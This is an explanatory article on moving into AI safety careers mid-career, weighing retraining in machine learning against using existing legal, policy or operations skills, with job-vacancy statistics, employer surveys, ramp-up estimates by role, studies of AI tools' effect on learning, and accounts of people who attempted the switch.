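The main objection to this approach is that people with a valuable skill tend to look for problems it can solve. They may choose safety work because it resembles their old job, even when something less familiar would be more useful. A commenter on the EquiStamp lawyer's post said that experienced professionals very commonly arrive wanting to apply their usual methods directly. The commenter wrote that the field needs their skills but also needs them to rethink from scratch how to use those skills. Citing the researcher Richard Ngo, the commenter added that many people who rushed to act before they understood the field may have done more harm than good.

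Radzaj's suggestions for lawyers show how this could happen. Some, such as designing AI agents that obey the law, bear directly on catastrophic risk. Others include helping courts cope with large volumes of AI-generated paperwork and deciding whether conversations with chatbots should be confidential. These are real legal problems, and Radzaj hopes they will draw lawyers into the field, but a litigator could spend years on them without making a dangerous model any less likely.

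Suing AI companies is a more disputed example. The same commenter fears that lawsuits make companies defensive, so that they focus on compliance instead of on whether their systems will stay safe as they grow more capable. Others replied that lawsuits damage reputations, and the EquiStamp lawyer said that cases over harm to chatbot users had led to productive conversations with policymakers. The commenter came to think lawyers were more useful than before, mostly because of discovery, in which a court makes the other side hand over internal documents. Neither side has shown that a lawsuit changed how a company trains its models.

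Those who favour using existing expertise reply that outsiders often don't see how rules and organisations fail in practice. Someone who has watched companies appear to follow a law while avoiding its purpose will notice loopholes that a newcomer would leave in the next law. The primer also guards against choosing by habit by advising readers to list the roles they could take, sort them roughly by how much good each would do, and only then consider which they would be good at. The lawyer can ask the people she meets what they most need before she mentions contracts.

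Retraining can reflect this bias too, since people who enjoy technical puzzles may choose machine learning because they like it or because it carries prestige. Gertler reports that Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that train newcomers, estimate that the field will train about 2,000 research fellows in 2026 and only about 300 fellows for other work. He also says that leaders across the field broadly agree that many people now in research or policy should be recruiting, training and supporting others instead.

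## Which skills employers ask for, and why experienced applicants are still rejected

If the field trains too many researchers and too few people for other work, job advertisements should show some sign of it. The table uses the analysis of 3,654 AI safety vacancies that appeared on the 80,000 Hours job board between March 2023 and March 2026. Each vacancy has one or more tags for the main skills the employer wants. The table shows how often each tag appeared on the whole board, at AI companies and in leadership posts. A dash means the analysis gives no figure.

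| Skill | All vacancies (3,654) | AI companies (645) | Leadership posts (349) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 43% | 37.1% | 8.6% |
| Policy | 24.4% | 14% | 33.8% |
| Software engineering | 20.7% | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Operations | 19.2% | 6.5% | 35.5% |
| Information security | 18.7% | 48.7% | 6% |
| Management | 14% | – | 52.4% |
| Legal | 1.2% | – | – |

Research is by far the most common tag, but it covers more than machine learning. Of the 1,571 research vacancies, 414 also had the policy tag and only 362 the software engineering tag. Zurek, who counted the vacancies, later reviewed the published evidence on hiring in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) and warned that "research" sometimes includes legal and policy research.

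Only 44 vacancies in three years had the legal tag, little more than one a month, and three quarters of those also listed policy or research skills. For the lawyer, a paper on who should pay when an AI system causes an accident would probably help more with these jobs than a course on neural networks. It would also help with some of the 890 policy vacancies.

AI companies asked for information security more often than any other skill. Anthropic had 253 of their 645 vacancies, but it asked for security about as often as the other companies did, so its large share doesn't explain the result. In two fifths of their security vacancies, the companies also asked for software engineering, so a security specialist who programs well would fit more of them than one who mainly carries out audits.

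Government bodies asked for policy skills in 54.9% of their vacancies. More than half of those vacancies were at the UK's AI Security Institute, which recruits many engineers. At other government bodies, only 11.7% of vacancies called for software engineering. Nonprofits asked for outreach skills, which include communications, in 21% of their vacancies, three times the rate across the whole job board, so they are the obvious place for a journalist to start.

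Few employers advertising leadership posts asked for research skills, but Zurek believes many of the field's current leaders are or were researchers. One reason is that funders and the programmes that support new organisations look for credibility, which people in this field mostly gain through research. Job advertisements may therefore understate how much a research background helps someone found an organisation.

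The percentages add up to well over 100 because a vacancy can have several tags. The tags cover only the most important skills. An employer may hire several people through one advertisement or advertise the same job twice. Many jobs are never posted on the board, and this is probably most common with senior ones.

80,000 Hours chooses which vacancies to include on its job board. *Understanding trends in our AI job postings*, which it wrote in early 2025, says that demand for policy skills on the board rose after mid-2023. At about the same time, 80,000 Hours had moved AI governance to the top of its career rankings, so some of the rise may reflect what its staff were looking for.

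The biggest problem is that the analysis counts jobs but not the people who could do them. Suppose each legal job attracted four suitable lawyers and each research job attracted 40 suitable researchers. A suitable lawyer would have a 25% chance at any job she applied for and a suitable researcher 2.5%, even though research jobs were 36 times as common. Nobody has published the real numbers. A low count of vacancies therefore can't establish the analysis's conclusion that the field probably doesn't need to attract more people from law, finance or data work.

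### Whom employers say they can't find

Three organisations have asked employers which jobs they struggle to fill. In 80,000 Hours' *Survey results*, Conor Barnes, who manages the job board, reports what he and Todd learned in 2025 from 38 people running leading AI safety organisations. BlueDot talked to more than ten hiring managers, and MATS Research conducted 23 interviews.

MATS Research found a shortage of supervisors, which keeps other applicants out because a senior researcher can guide only a few juniors well. Once an organisation reaches that limit, it can take on only people who choose good questions and plan their own projects. It can't easily tell who those people are, because someone who does well in a three-month fellowship may have relied on a mentor throughout. Some interviewees therefore wanted longer trials, while others preferred four-week ones to test more people.

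Managers told BlueDot that they also want people who can take charge of work without much help, in research and other roles. They would accept a strong record from outside AI safety, whether from years in a profession or a few impressive projects. BlueDot's examples include a communications lead who has managed large budgets and a policy lead who has worked directly with government. Most of these employers have fewer than 50 staff and can't match the pay at big technology companies, so they also look for signs that an applicant cares about the risks from AI.

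The 38 heads were more encouraging about how much experience applicants need. Several told 80,000 Hours that, outside technical research, a talented person or someone with one to three years' relevant experience could get a job after a BlueDot course or a fellowship. Barnes concludes that people often don't need ten years of experience to contribute. The heads had most trouble finding good chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know about AI safety.

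Employers lack senior people but will accept three years' experience. These findings differ partly because MATS Research asked mostly about technical research, which the heads' estimate leaves out. Employers may also mean something other than age when they ask for seniority. Many of the vacancies in *AIS Hiring Snapshot* had senior titles, but only 11 of the 69 stated a minimum number of years' experience, and the median minimum was four.

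Ben West, who hires generalists, made the same distinction in a reply to Marais. He had considered putting "senior" in job titles but thought it would discourage talented young people, because the word suggests years of work as well as skill. Most of the AI jobs that 80,000 Hours posted in 2023 and 2024 were for people with one to nine years of experience, but employers often told it that they would also love to hire people with decades. They may fill those jobs without advertising.

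The lawyer's fifteen years would satisfy any of these requirements, but a manager who wants someone to run a project alone will care more about what the lawyer has run than how long she has practised. She could describe a dispute she settled or a compliance programme she built. If she retrained in machine learning, she would have nothing comparable to show in that field for several years.

All three studies come from organisations that train or advise newcomers, and each organisation has some interest in finding that employers want what it offers. BlueDot, for example, ends its account by inviting readers to take its free course. MATS Research's finding is more convincing because it is awkward for MATS, whose fellowship adds to the number of juniors who need supervision. None of the studies gives the number of respondents who held each view. Zurek reaches similar conclusions about senior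 people but relies heavily on MATS, so this agreement adds little evidence.

### Hundreds of applicants for one job

Experienced people have trouble getting hired even for roles that employers say they can't fill. *AI safety is maturing* draws on eight accounts from senior staff at AI safety organisations, mostly ones that work on governance or on recruiting and training people. It found that the most reliable way into operations or management was to know someone inside. In 2026 the same interviewers talked to 18 experienced professionals who were trying to move into the field and seven people on the hiring side. Thirteen people, with an average of 15 years' experience, called the move the most complicated career change they had made.

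One organisation in the 2026 interviews received 670 applications for one special projects post, and reviewers spent between 30 seconds and five minutes on each applicant. A senior professional went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team. These included eight hours of work tests, several interviews with the organisation's leaders and a work trial. Another candidate spent weeks on tests, then found that the final interviewer didn't know what she had submitted.

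Employers are slow to hire partly because they fear choosing the wrong person, and some would rather leave a post empty. But Zurek points out that a good head of operations might allow an organisation to take on several more researchers. If the post stays empty for eight months, those researchers may have to wait too.

Many managers also can't judge experience from other fields. Three organisations in the 2026 interviews admitted they had trouble judging outside credentials, and nine applicants didn't know what employers would count as evidence of ability. Someone with ten years in product management had heard that building something would show initiative, but nobody could say what to build. A commenter with more than 20 years in public health had heard several times that former government employees were too rigid for AI safety. The commenter replied that public health staff constantly have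 to act on new problems without enough information.

Some employers had good reasons to distrust an impressive CV, so not every rejection of an experienced applicant was a mistake. One organisation found that candidates with strong operations CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background did very well by setting sensible priorities, working thoroughly and showing independent judgement. A recruiter also met applicants who couldn't discuss the experience listed on their CVs.

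The work tests may themselves be flawed, however. One applicant's test covered different skills from those in the job description. In eight cases, interviewers were still learning how to assess the applicant's kind of work. A finance director, for example, might do badly because the questions came from someone who had never managed a budget.

These interviews show that such things happen but not how often. Most of the 18 professionals came forward after the first article, which described how hard it is for generalists to enter the field. People who had entered it easily had less reason to respond. The interviewers are trying to make the same move at their own expense, and they acknowledge that this makes them more likely to see a problem. They also didn't distinguish people who had found jobs from those still looking.

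### The argument from context

Gergő Gáspár has met dozens of experienced professionals at conferences, and thinks many of them are rejected because they have plenty of skill but too little context for the job. For him, context includes knowing who has influenced or opposed the movement.

Gáspár describes a highly skilled professional who applied to be chief of staff at the foundation Open Philanthropy. The foundation rejected the applicant in the first round, and the applicant couldn't see why. After attending a conference for people in the movement, the applicant told Gáspár that the decision now made sense.

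Gáspár thinks employers may prefer a less experienced candidate who knows the debates because they worry about constant arguments with a senior colleague over which risks matter most. He adds that they expect older people to be harder to persuade. If he is right, an employer who says an applicant lacks context may be judging her partly by her age, and more reading won't overcome that objection.

As a remedy, he suggests reading and meeting people, and he says both can work fairly fast. He also guesses that employers fill 30–50% of paid jobs without an open hiring round. A conference may therefore help someone hear about a job as well as understand it.

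BlueDot likewise names context as the biggest barrier for capable newcomers. Several people interviewed for *AI safety is maturing* thought a competent senior professional could learn enough for most generalist jobs in weeks. One organisation hired someone with no AI safety experience to manage its relations with other institutions. The new employee learned what was necessary in a few weeks and made the organisation much more efficient.

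A commenter on that article thought this too optimistic. They argued that an organisation could employ someone who would only ever be an accountant, but that promoting them to a strategic role would be risky. Another organisation might also see the experience on the accountant's CV and offer them a strategic role. According to Zurek, organisations can usually hire outsiders for finance or legal work, so a lawyer who wants to handle a nonprofit's contracts needs less context than one who wants to run its policy programme.

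One difficulty with Gáspár's argument is that employers don't always distinguish understanding the context of a job from being committed to it. A commenter on Marais's account illustrated the difference with an unrelated job, where they understood the product and everyone involved with it but thought the product wasn't that great and would probably leave for a better offer. In AI safety, a manager may wrongly take an applicant's unfamiliar vocabulary as a sign that she doesn't care about the risks.

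In the 2026 interviews, five people involved in hiring described questions that were meant to assess values but tested familiarity with the community, such as which events an applicant had attended. A busy parent in a city with no such events could care deeply about AI safety and still answer poorly. Reading would improve her vocabulary, but she still wouldn't have spent several years getting to know the people who recommend candidates.

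Employers also disagree about what to look for first. According to *AI safety is maturing*, some look for commitment and expect new staff to learn the rest. Others look for professional competence, reasoning that anybody willing to accept the field's pay must already be fairly committed. The lawyer's application could succeed at one organisation and fail in the first round at another, so one rejection is poor evidence that she needs to retrain.

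### Too little knowledge or too few jobs

The rival explanation is that many applicants know enough but there are too few jobs for them. The forum post *80,000 Hours says we need more people* asks why strong candidates struggle if the field needs staff so badly. Barnes replied in February 2026 that applicants with excellent credentials often lack the context or particular skills for a job, but that organisations also lack the management capacity to take on more people.

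The post's writer was not satisfied, arguing that when technology companies urgently needed staff during the pandemic, they expanded quickly and trained people who weren't a perfect fit. To the writer, an employer that can choose among hundreds of strong applicants and accepts only a perfect fit doesn't seem short of people. A commenter on *A Complete Overview of Our AI Safety Talent Pipelines* similarly complained that when jobs attract 300 to 500 applicants and employers take only the top candidate, equally capable people get discouraged and find work in other fields.

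Large numbers of applications are weak evidence for this view. A forum user familiar with one round that drew more than 1,200 said that over 800 had no chance, many because applicants had filled in the forms automatically. A hiring manager in the 2026 interviews gave better evidence, reporting that at least 20 people per round routinely looked ready to advance. If 20 equally good candidates compete for each job, each has a 5% chance per round and would have to enter 14 rounds to have an even chance of at least one offer. Extra study might move one candidate ahead of the other 19, but it would not increase the number of jobs.

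Organisers of a training programme for generalists say, by contrast, that research advertisements often attract dozens of qualified applicants, whereas other advertisements may draw hundreds of applications but no more than five people who meet the core requirements. Those requirements include general competence, strong commitment and a good knowledge of AI safety, so we can't conclude from the low figure that applicants lack professional skill. The figure also comes from people with a programme to promote. The hiring manager's 20 candidates, too, may have looked good only on paper, before any work test.

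People who have context and still can't find work are a better test of the two explanations. Marais spent six months redesigning websites for two AI safety organisations without pay, took career advice, attended a conference and completed a short course. By June 2026 she had promising leads but no paid contract. Cathy Bogaart, who commented on her account, has more than 20 years' experience in communications and has already worked for AI safety organisations. She too had heard that the field needed her skills but saw little evidence of it. These are only two people, and neither account shows how good the competing applicants were, but both probably needed more than a little extra reading to find work.

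Another commenter on Marais's account concluded that people shouldn't need months of unpaid work to enter a field with a real shortage, and suggested saying that the field lacks "highly skilled generalists". West, the hiring manager, saw the point but couldn't find a good way to put it in an advertisement. Asking for people who have already done the same job would exclude many who could do it, and asking for people who think they can do it would mostly test their confidence. He said referrals from trusted contacts solve this problem but stop him from hiring outside his own circle.

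Jobs are scarce partly because some organisations with funding have nobody to supervise new staff. MATS Research also heard of larger organisations that could have supervised more people but had internal limits on staff numbers. Funders are short of people too. Zurek cites an estimate that 30 to 60 people worldwide decide on AI safety grants, and reports that they leave promising opportunities unfunded because they lack time. The largest funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), tripled its technical grantmaking team in a year and was still struggling to find good candidates.

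Both explanations can therefore be true, and each problem can make the other worse. An organisation with too few experienced managers can't create many jobs. If it also rejects experienced managers because it can't judge their track records or doubts their commitment, it will stay small. Zurek has heard that employers looking for senior operations staff often have to choose between committed juniors and experienced people who don't share their aims. An experienced manager who does share them would help with both problems. Nobody has measured how many rejections come from lack of context and how many from lack of jobs.

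Neither explanation is a strong argument for retraining in machine learning. If the lawyer lacks context, she could take BlueDot's 30-hour course and then ask people in the field to criticise her application. If there are too few jobs, retraining would only move her from competing for legal and policy work to competing with the 2,000 or so research fellows of 2026. Employers also told MATS Research that they expect to need fewer junior technical staff within two to five years.

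Technical study makes more sense when an employer has named a technical skill that the applicant lacks. Zurek mentions unpublished evidence of strong demand for people who combine policy knowledge with technical understanding. For example, a lawyer who keeps getting rejected for policy jobs because she can't explain how companies test their models should learn how that testing works.

The stage at which she is rejected may suggest why. If employers reject her on her CV, they may not understand her experience or may doubt that she has enough context on AI safety, or a reviewer who spent 30 seconds on it may have missed something. Poor results in several well-designed work tests would suggest that she needs more skill or is applying for the wrong kind of job. Employers seldom explain their decisions, so she may have to ask someone who hires for similar roles to look at her work. Gáspár thinks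 that people who keep reaching the later rounds will eventually get a job. If she is one of them, she would probably do better to keep applying than to start a degree.

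## How long it takes to become useful, role by role

Estimates of how long it takes to move into AI safety range from a few weeks to most of a decade, partly because advisers are timing different stages. The first stage is learning enough about the field to discuss it. The second, the ramp-up, is learning to do work that other people can use, which takes longer. The third is finding someone who will pay for that work, which takes more time still and is much harder to predict.

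Matt Beard, who advises career changers at 80,000 Hours, thinks everyone entering the field should do a couple of dozen hours of basic reading and listening. They should then be able to talk for half an hour with someone at an AI safety conference and come across as understanding the main problems and a few possible solutions. At the pace he suggests, about 30 minutes a day, 24 hours of material takes about seven weeks. Most jobs don't require people to build a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, but applicants should know what one is and why it matters.

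Many people on research fellowships produce their first useful results before they get a job in AI safety. In *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, an older survey of MATS fellowship alumni, 68% had published alignment research during or since the programme, most often as a post on the forum LessWrong. Other people find a job before they finish training. When ARENA's course ended in June 2026, six of its 26 participants had full-time safety jobs to go to, and all six had received their offers before the course began.

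### From software engineer to research contributor

Research contributors mostly program in Python. They also need the basic mathematics that Ziegler described, including linear algebra, because a neural network works by multiplying large tables of numbers. An engineer who has written business software for ten years can probably learn Python quickly, though she may have forgotten the mathematics. The lawyer would have to learn to program first, which could easily take longer than the rest of the retraining.

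The next step is to learn how neural networks work and how to train them. ARENA (Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator) teaches this in London over five weeks. An optional first week covers the basics. Participants then spend a week on transformers and how to study their inner workings, a week on reinforcement learning, a week on testing language models and a week on a project of their own.

At the end of the 2026 course, ARENA asked participants how long they would have needed to learn each part equally well on their own. Their average estimates were 2.6 weeks for the basics, 2.4 for transformers, 3.3 for reinforcement learning and 1.3 for testing models. The total is 9.6 weeks, compared with four weeks of teaching. At 40 hours a week, that would be about 380 hours, nearly twice the most that 80,000 Hours' primer recommends for people with work experience. Someone studying ten hours a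 week would need about nine months.

These are guesses by people who had just finished a course they enjoyed, and most career changers would start with less preparation. Twelve of the 26 had a doctorate or were working on one, and eight had already done some work or research in AI safety. Only four had worked as professional software engineers for more than a year, although earlier courses attracted more mid-career engineers. Applicants take a coding test, and ARENA doesn't consider the course truly entry-level.

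Many people who plan to study alone would never finish. *Widening AI safety's talent pipeline* describes TARA, a part-time course with weekly Saturday sessions. On average, the 19 participants who answered put their chance of completing ARENA's curriculum alone at 41.8%, and nine of them put it at 30% or lower. Participants studied for about three and a half hours a week outside the Saturday sessions, which many people could combine with a job. An ARENA participant similarly valued that course less for its speed than because "it provided the structure and motivation for it to actually happen".

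After learning the basics, people usually reimplement published research. In *Ryan Carey on how to transition from being a software engineer*, Carey, who was a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute when he gave the advice in 2019, suggested that engineers spend a month trying to replicate a paper from a safety workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. He said a beginner would normally need one to six weeks of full-time work per paper. Engineers who took much longer probably needed to improve their replication skills before they could work in the field.

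Under Carey's plan, engineers would apply for internships at the same time. If they got none, they could look for ordinary machine learning jobs or consider a master's degree. If that failed, they could spend three months replicating more papers and then apply again. He thought six months of replications was the right choice much more often than six months of mathematics. He added that someone who still couldn't get an internship, a reasonably good industry job or a place on one of the world's top 50 master's programmes might not be suited to this work, and could look for other useful software work or give money instead.

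His figures date from before AI agents could write much of the code, and even then people disagreed about how long a replication took. *Levelling Up in AI Safety Research Engineering*, a later guide that divides the path into levels with concrete goals, originally allowed 10 to 20 hours per paper, but its writer removed the estimate because it was probably too low. The time depends on how complicated the paper is and whether the learner tries to reproduce one important graph or nearly every result. GabeM's *ML Safety Research Advice* recommends reproducing only the key results. It also warns that it is easy to keep taking classes, and recommends moving on to research projects after one or two.

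An experienced engineer can be useful at this stage, possibly within weeks of starting. BlueDot suggests choosing a published paper whose code is available, trying to run the code, and fixing whatever is broken. The engineer might replace a missing software component or write clearer instructions, using skills from her old job to save other researchers time.

An original project is harder because nobody knows whether the idea will work. Beginners often choose questions that are too large or that nobody needs answered, so it helps to borrow an idea from a senior researcher. A fellowship provides a senior researcher to work with. The MATS summer programme lasted 12 weeks, and most fellows worked on an independent project planned with a mentor (MATS, 2026). The autumn 2026 programme is ten weeks long, and the next one runs from 19 January to 10 April 2027. Fellows on the 12-week version normally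 commit 40 hours a week, so few could keep another job.

MATS doesn't require machine learning experience, and many of its fellows have come from mathematics, physics, policy research or security studies. Applicants still need some evidence of ability. MATS says the strongest have good references and a record of research or other competence relevant to the work they want to do. It suggests that people improve their chances by taking a course such as ARENA or publishing a research project.

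About three quarters of fellows continue their research for another six to 12 months, which MATS also funds. Their whole programme lasts nine to 15 months. MATS expects them to work with a lot of independence by then, so this is probably when many first become useful without close supervision.

Waiting for a programme to start adds several months. Applications for the summer 2026 programme closed on 18 January, successful applicants heard in March or April, and the programme began in June. If the engineer had spent ten weeks on ARENA's material and six on a replication, then applied on the last day, she would have waited about 19 weeks for the programme to start. The programme lasted 12 weeks, so she would have finished about 47 weeks after she began studying. That is close to the year allowed for study and job hunting in the research engineer guide mentioned earlier.

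Only 28 of those weeks are full-time preparation. She could spend the other 19 on an original project or at her old job. But the calculation assumes she gets into a very selective fellowship on her first attempt, and she might still have no job when it ends.

### Whether AI assistants speed up the learning

An AI assistant could shorten the months of study by explaining errors as soon as they appear. But if it writes the program for the learner, they may finish the exercise without learning much.

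Anthropic, which sells a coding assistant, tested this in a randomised trial with 52 mostly junior software engineers. They all used Python regularly but didn't know Trio, a Python library for programs that handle several tasks at once. They had 35 minutes to build two features with it. One group could use an AI assistant that would write the correct code if asked, and the other worked without AI. Everyone then took a quiz without help.

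The engineers who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the others. The gap was largest on questions about finding and explaining errors in code, which is much of what people do when an AI agent writes the first draft. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference was small enough to be due to chance. Some of them spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

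How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. Seven engineers who asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged 65% and took about 22 minutes. Four who left all the coding to the assistant scored 39% and took 19.5 minutes. Another four, who repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code, had the lowest scores, at 24%, and took the longest, at 31 minutes. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own methods, so the engineers who asked about concepts may have been better to begin with.

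*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) describes a similar result among 55 programming students. Those who used ChatGPT spent 16.4 minutes on the tasks, and those without AI spent 24.1. Immediately afterwards, 48% of the ChatGPT group could accurately recall a line of their code, compared with 85% of the group without AI. The extra time that group spent on their programs may explain part of the difference.

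Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that AI helped students learn when study time was kept equal. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students who were allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a subsequent test without it. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, although a gap of that size could fairly easily arise by chance.

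Most students who used AI asked it to explain things, and they seemed to keep what they had gained. The few who had it write their essays got much better marks for them, but lost that advantage when they wrote another unaided. The students had chosen how to use AI, so Contractor and Reyes looked at six experiments that steered some learners towards using it as a tutor. In four of them, those learners did better on later tests.

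Different instructions may explain why the Anthropic trial and the undergraduate experiment reached opposite results. Anthropic encouraged its engineers to work as quickly as possible. Contractor and Reyes told students that their task was to learn the subject and that their payment depended on how well they did. A career changer who has set aside six months to study is more like the students, unless she is rushing to finish a project before a fellowship deadline.

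Programming may also differ from other subjects. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) combined ten studies of people learning to program. On average, AI raised learners' results by 0.14 standard deviations, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.18 to 0.47, so the true effect could be a modest loss or a substantial gain. Results also varied widely between studies.

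None of these experiments followed people through months of full-time study. More generally, *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that controlled studies can measure what people learn, but only in small groups, while AI companies' usage records cover huge numbers of people but don't show what they have learned. However, ARENA's 2026 participants estimated that the transformer material would take them an average of 2.4 weeks to learn on their own, down from 3.2 weeks in the previous course and 3.5 in the one before that. Better AI tutors might be one reason, but the latest participants also had more academic training.

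A learner who relies on AI may not notice that she is falling behind. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming practice site, from 2018 to 2025. Yao points out that two people can submit equally good AI-assisted programs and differ greatly in skill. Yao also argues that supervised contests that ban AI tend to admit people who have used it to support their practice rather than replace it. Coding tests for fellowships can expose the same difference. An engineer could check her progress by solving one problem a week without AI.

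### Learning to lead research

Research leads write less code than contributors. According to the *AI safety technical research career review*, they need a better grasp of theory and stronger research taste, the ability to judge which questions are worth pursuing. A doctorate takes three to six years, and a year or two as a research assistant beforehand brings the total to between four and eight. A person who started at 42 would finish between the ages of 46 and 50.

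Courses give little practice in choosing research questions because the teacher has already picked exercises that are worth doing and have known answers. A doctoral student may spend six months on an idea before discovering that the effect she was studying came from a fault in her data. At about six months per project, she can complete six to 12 during a doctorate and learn from her bad choices. Someone on a 12-week fellowship has time for one project, usually with a mentor who prevents the worst choices.

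People can get this practice in a job, but not necessarily faster. Ziegler had done safety research for five years when he began leading it at METR. He earned a salary during that time, which matters to someone with a mortgage, and produced useful work from early on.

A scientist who already has a doctorate can skip most of this, as ARENA's 2026 participants from epidemiology, neuroscience and particle physics presumably could. She might be able to contribute usefully within a few months, but any estimate of how soon she could lead a project would be a guess.

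### When existing skills are the main qualification

The primer's range of 20 to 200 hours of preparation is wide because it covers very different jobs. An accountant at a safety nonprofit can be useful almost immediately, and the newcomer who took over one organisation's relations with other institutions needed only a few weeks. A policy director needs longer because she has to choose between proposals that experts disagree about.

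Policy staff often mainly need to add some technical knowledge. MATS encourages applications from policy professionals who write well, know how government works and understand AI systems well enough to discuss them. It is especially interested in people who have worked on national security, cybersecurity, US-China relations, biosecurity or nuclear policy. ML4Good offered a shorter option in Europe in summer 2026, with eight-day residential bootcamps that could fit into annual leave and had a separate track for people going into policy, strategy or operations.

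A biologist who wants to test whether models give dangerous advice has somewhat more to learn. ARENA's participants estimated that they could have learned the material from its week on testing language models in 1.3 weeks on their own, less than for any other part of the course, but they could all program. A biologist who leaves the programming to an engineer would probably need several weeks to learn what makes a good test. A security engineer might need about as long to learn the new parts of her work, though no one seems to have measured this.

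Beard's more general estimate is that people from many backgrounds can switch into AI safety within three months if they are efficient and driven. He expects them to do the basic reading and try small projects over a weekend or a few evenings to find out what they are good at. He says they should also talk to people in the field, publish some of their work and apply for jobs and fellowships while still learning. He recommends visiting San Francisco, London or Washington, or moving there, which is much easier for some people than others.

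He makes an exception for people without much direct experience in the work they want to do. They might first need an intermediate job outside AI safety for about a year, for example in software engineering, communications or a member of Congress's office. The lawyer could therefore be ready for a job interpreting AI rules in three months. If she wanted to negotiate legislation and had never worked in politics, she should plan for more than a year. For machine learning research, three months would barely cover ARENA's material, even if she already knew how to program.

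Beard bases his advice on conversations with hundreds of people, and says that almost everyone he advised who found work in AI safety had followed these steps. He doesn't say how many others followed them and didn't find work, so we can't tell how often a three-month pivot succeeds. The eight-month hiring process described earlier would by itself make a three-month pivot impossible. Three months is more believable as the time an experienced person needs to become a serious applicant than as the time until she earns a salary.

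### Estimates by role

The ramp-up times below assume full-time preparation unless otherwise noted, and exclude time spent waiting for a course or job offer. Several are rough because they combine figures given above.

| Role | Starting background | Ramp-up | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research contributor | Software engineer | About six months; Ziegler took six weeks | Weak: participants' guesses, a guide from 2019 and the length of a fellowship |
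| Research contributor | Lawyer with no programming experience | About 1½ to 2½ years, if she takes a master's degree first | Very weak: inferred from the length of the degree and the row above |
| Research lead | No research experience | Four to eight years, including time as a research assistant | Fair for the length of a doctorate; weak on whether a person needs one |
| Research lead | Doctorate in another science | A few months to start as a contributor, then an unknown time | Very weak: judgement |
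| Policy or legal specialist | Lawyer or civil servant with relevant experience | Two to 20 weeks at ten hours a week | Weak: advisers' judgement |
| Policy specialist | No experience of government or regulation | About a year in an intermediate job, plus the reading | Weak: one adviser's judgement |
| Operations or management | Experienced manager | A few weeks; longer for jobs that involve strategy | Weak: a few interviews and one reported hire |
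| Security specialist | Security engineer | Several weeks | Very weak: inferred from how much the work overlaps |
| Tester of biological risks | Biologist | Several weeks, if an engineer builds the tests | Very weak: inferred from one part of ARENA's course |

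## What happened to people who tried

Nobody seems to have followed a group of career changers from when they began preparing until they either found a job in AI safety or gave up. Most of what we know about attempts from start to finish therefore comes from people's accounts of their own.

### Three attempts at machine learning

In 2017, a web developer left work to learn machine learning. The developer roughly followed a curriculum that Dario Amodei had set out on an 80,000 Hours podcast, and discussed the plan with several people, including an 80,000 Hours adviser. A year later, the developer had applied to perhaps four safety organisations, including OpenAI, and had no offers. By then they were too burned out to interview even for ordinary machine learning jobs, and they went back to web development.

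The developer doesn't say how much the year cost, but now advises others to apply for funding early, protect their savings, find people to study with and set a firm date for returning to paid work. Four applications are too few to judge anyone's ability by. The next step in Carey's plan would have been an industry job in machine learning, but the developer had no energy left to look for one.

Richard Möhn tried for four years to move into AI safety, as he recounts in *I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020). He had a bachelor's degree in computer science and lived in Kagoshima, in southern Japan. From April 2016 he spent a year as a research student at the local university. He then worked part-time and wrote programs that he hoped would persuade safety organisations to hire him, but none did. During 2019 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano funded him for nine months. Möhn had settled on $5,000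 a month, or about $45,000 in all. Two charitable funds then refused him grants. A research camp in Toronto accepted him and chose his proposal for one of its teams, but he couldn't find the money to live on during the camp.

Möhn thought that his results were too weak to keep Christiano's support, and that he knew too few people who could vouch for him to the two funds. He knew more than most young researchers about writing software and working professionally, but less about mathematics, machine learning and how to do research, which seemed to matter more. Two weeks after publishing this, he added that his biggest mistake had been to chase results and jobs before learning the basics. Nine months later he thought the projects might have been fine if he had stuck to one area, perhaps programming languages, which already interested him. Since Möhn couldn't settle on one explanation for his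 own case, we should be careful with other people's explanations of theirs.

After four years of trying to become a researcher, he left to do work he enjoyed, which he listed as software, operations and probably management. Within months he was useful to the field as an organiser. That autumn he began coordinating applications for the next AI Safety Camp, the programme that had accepted him for Toronto.

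Another developer, with several years of senior experience, planned in early 2022 to become a research engineer at an AI lab within about six months. Open Philanthropy gave them some support, and a machine learning safety bootcamp paid a stipend, but neither provided a stable income. They emigrated after Russia invaded Ukraine, at a time when they couldn't yet read research in English fast enough. They also spent too long on theory, although they were clearly better suited to experiments.

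In 2023 they spent 453 hours on one project, which led to a paper at a NeurIPS workshop. They now think they should have published what they had after a few months and stopped. They also took part in ARENA and MATS. The result they value most came from the UK's AI Security Institute, which accepted two of their proposals for testing AI models and paid a bounty for one. Each proposal took a few hours to write, and building the test took about three weeks.

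By 2024 this developer was working independently and hadn't got the lab job they wanted. But they had produced a test that a government body was willing to pay for, so the attempt was not a complete failure. They advise beginners to choose projects of one or two months that a senior researcher has approved, because small projects let them find out sooner whether their work is any good.

### A policy degree and no interviews

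A Canadian software developer with about five years' experience retrained in policy instead of machine learning. They had studied philosophy at Oxford and taught themselves some statistics and calculus. By early 2023 they were exhausted by programming. They thought machine learning researchers and policymakers were failing to understand each other, and that someone who knew both fields could help.

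They took a master's degree in international affairs on several scholarships and wrote a thesis on how states should prepare for an AI crisis. They helped teach statistics, completed an online machine learning course and did a summer internship in government. Every couple of weeks, they sent a senior official a summary of new safety research. After graduating in October 2025, they applied for every government job that sounded related to technology policy, including some that only insiders could see. They also applied to every organisation that had vacancies and a connection to the International AI Safety Report, a large review of the evidence on AI risks, but none of their applications led to an interview.

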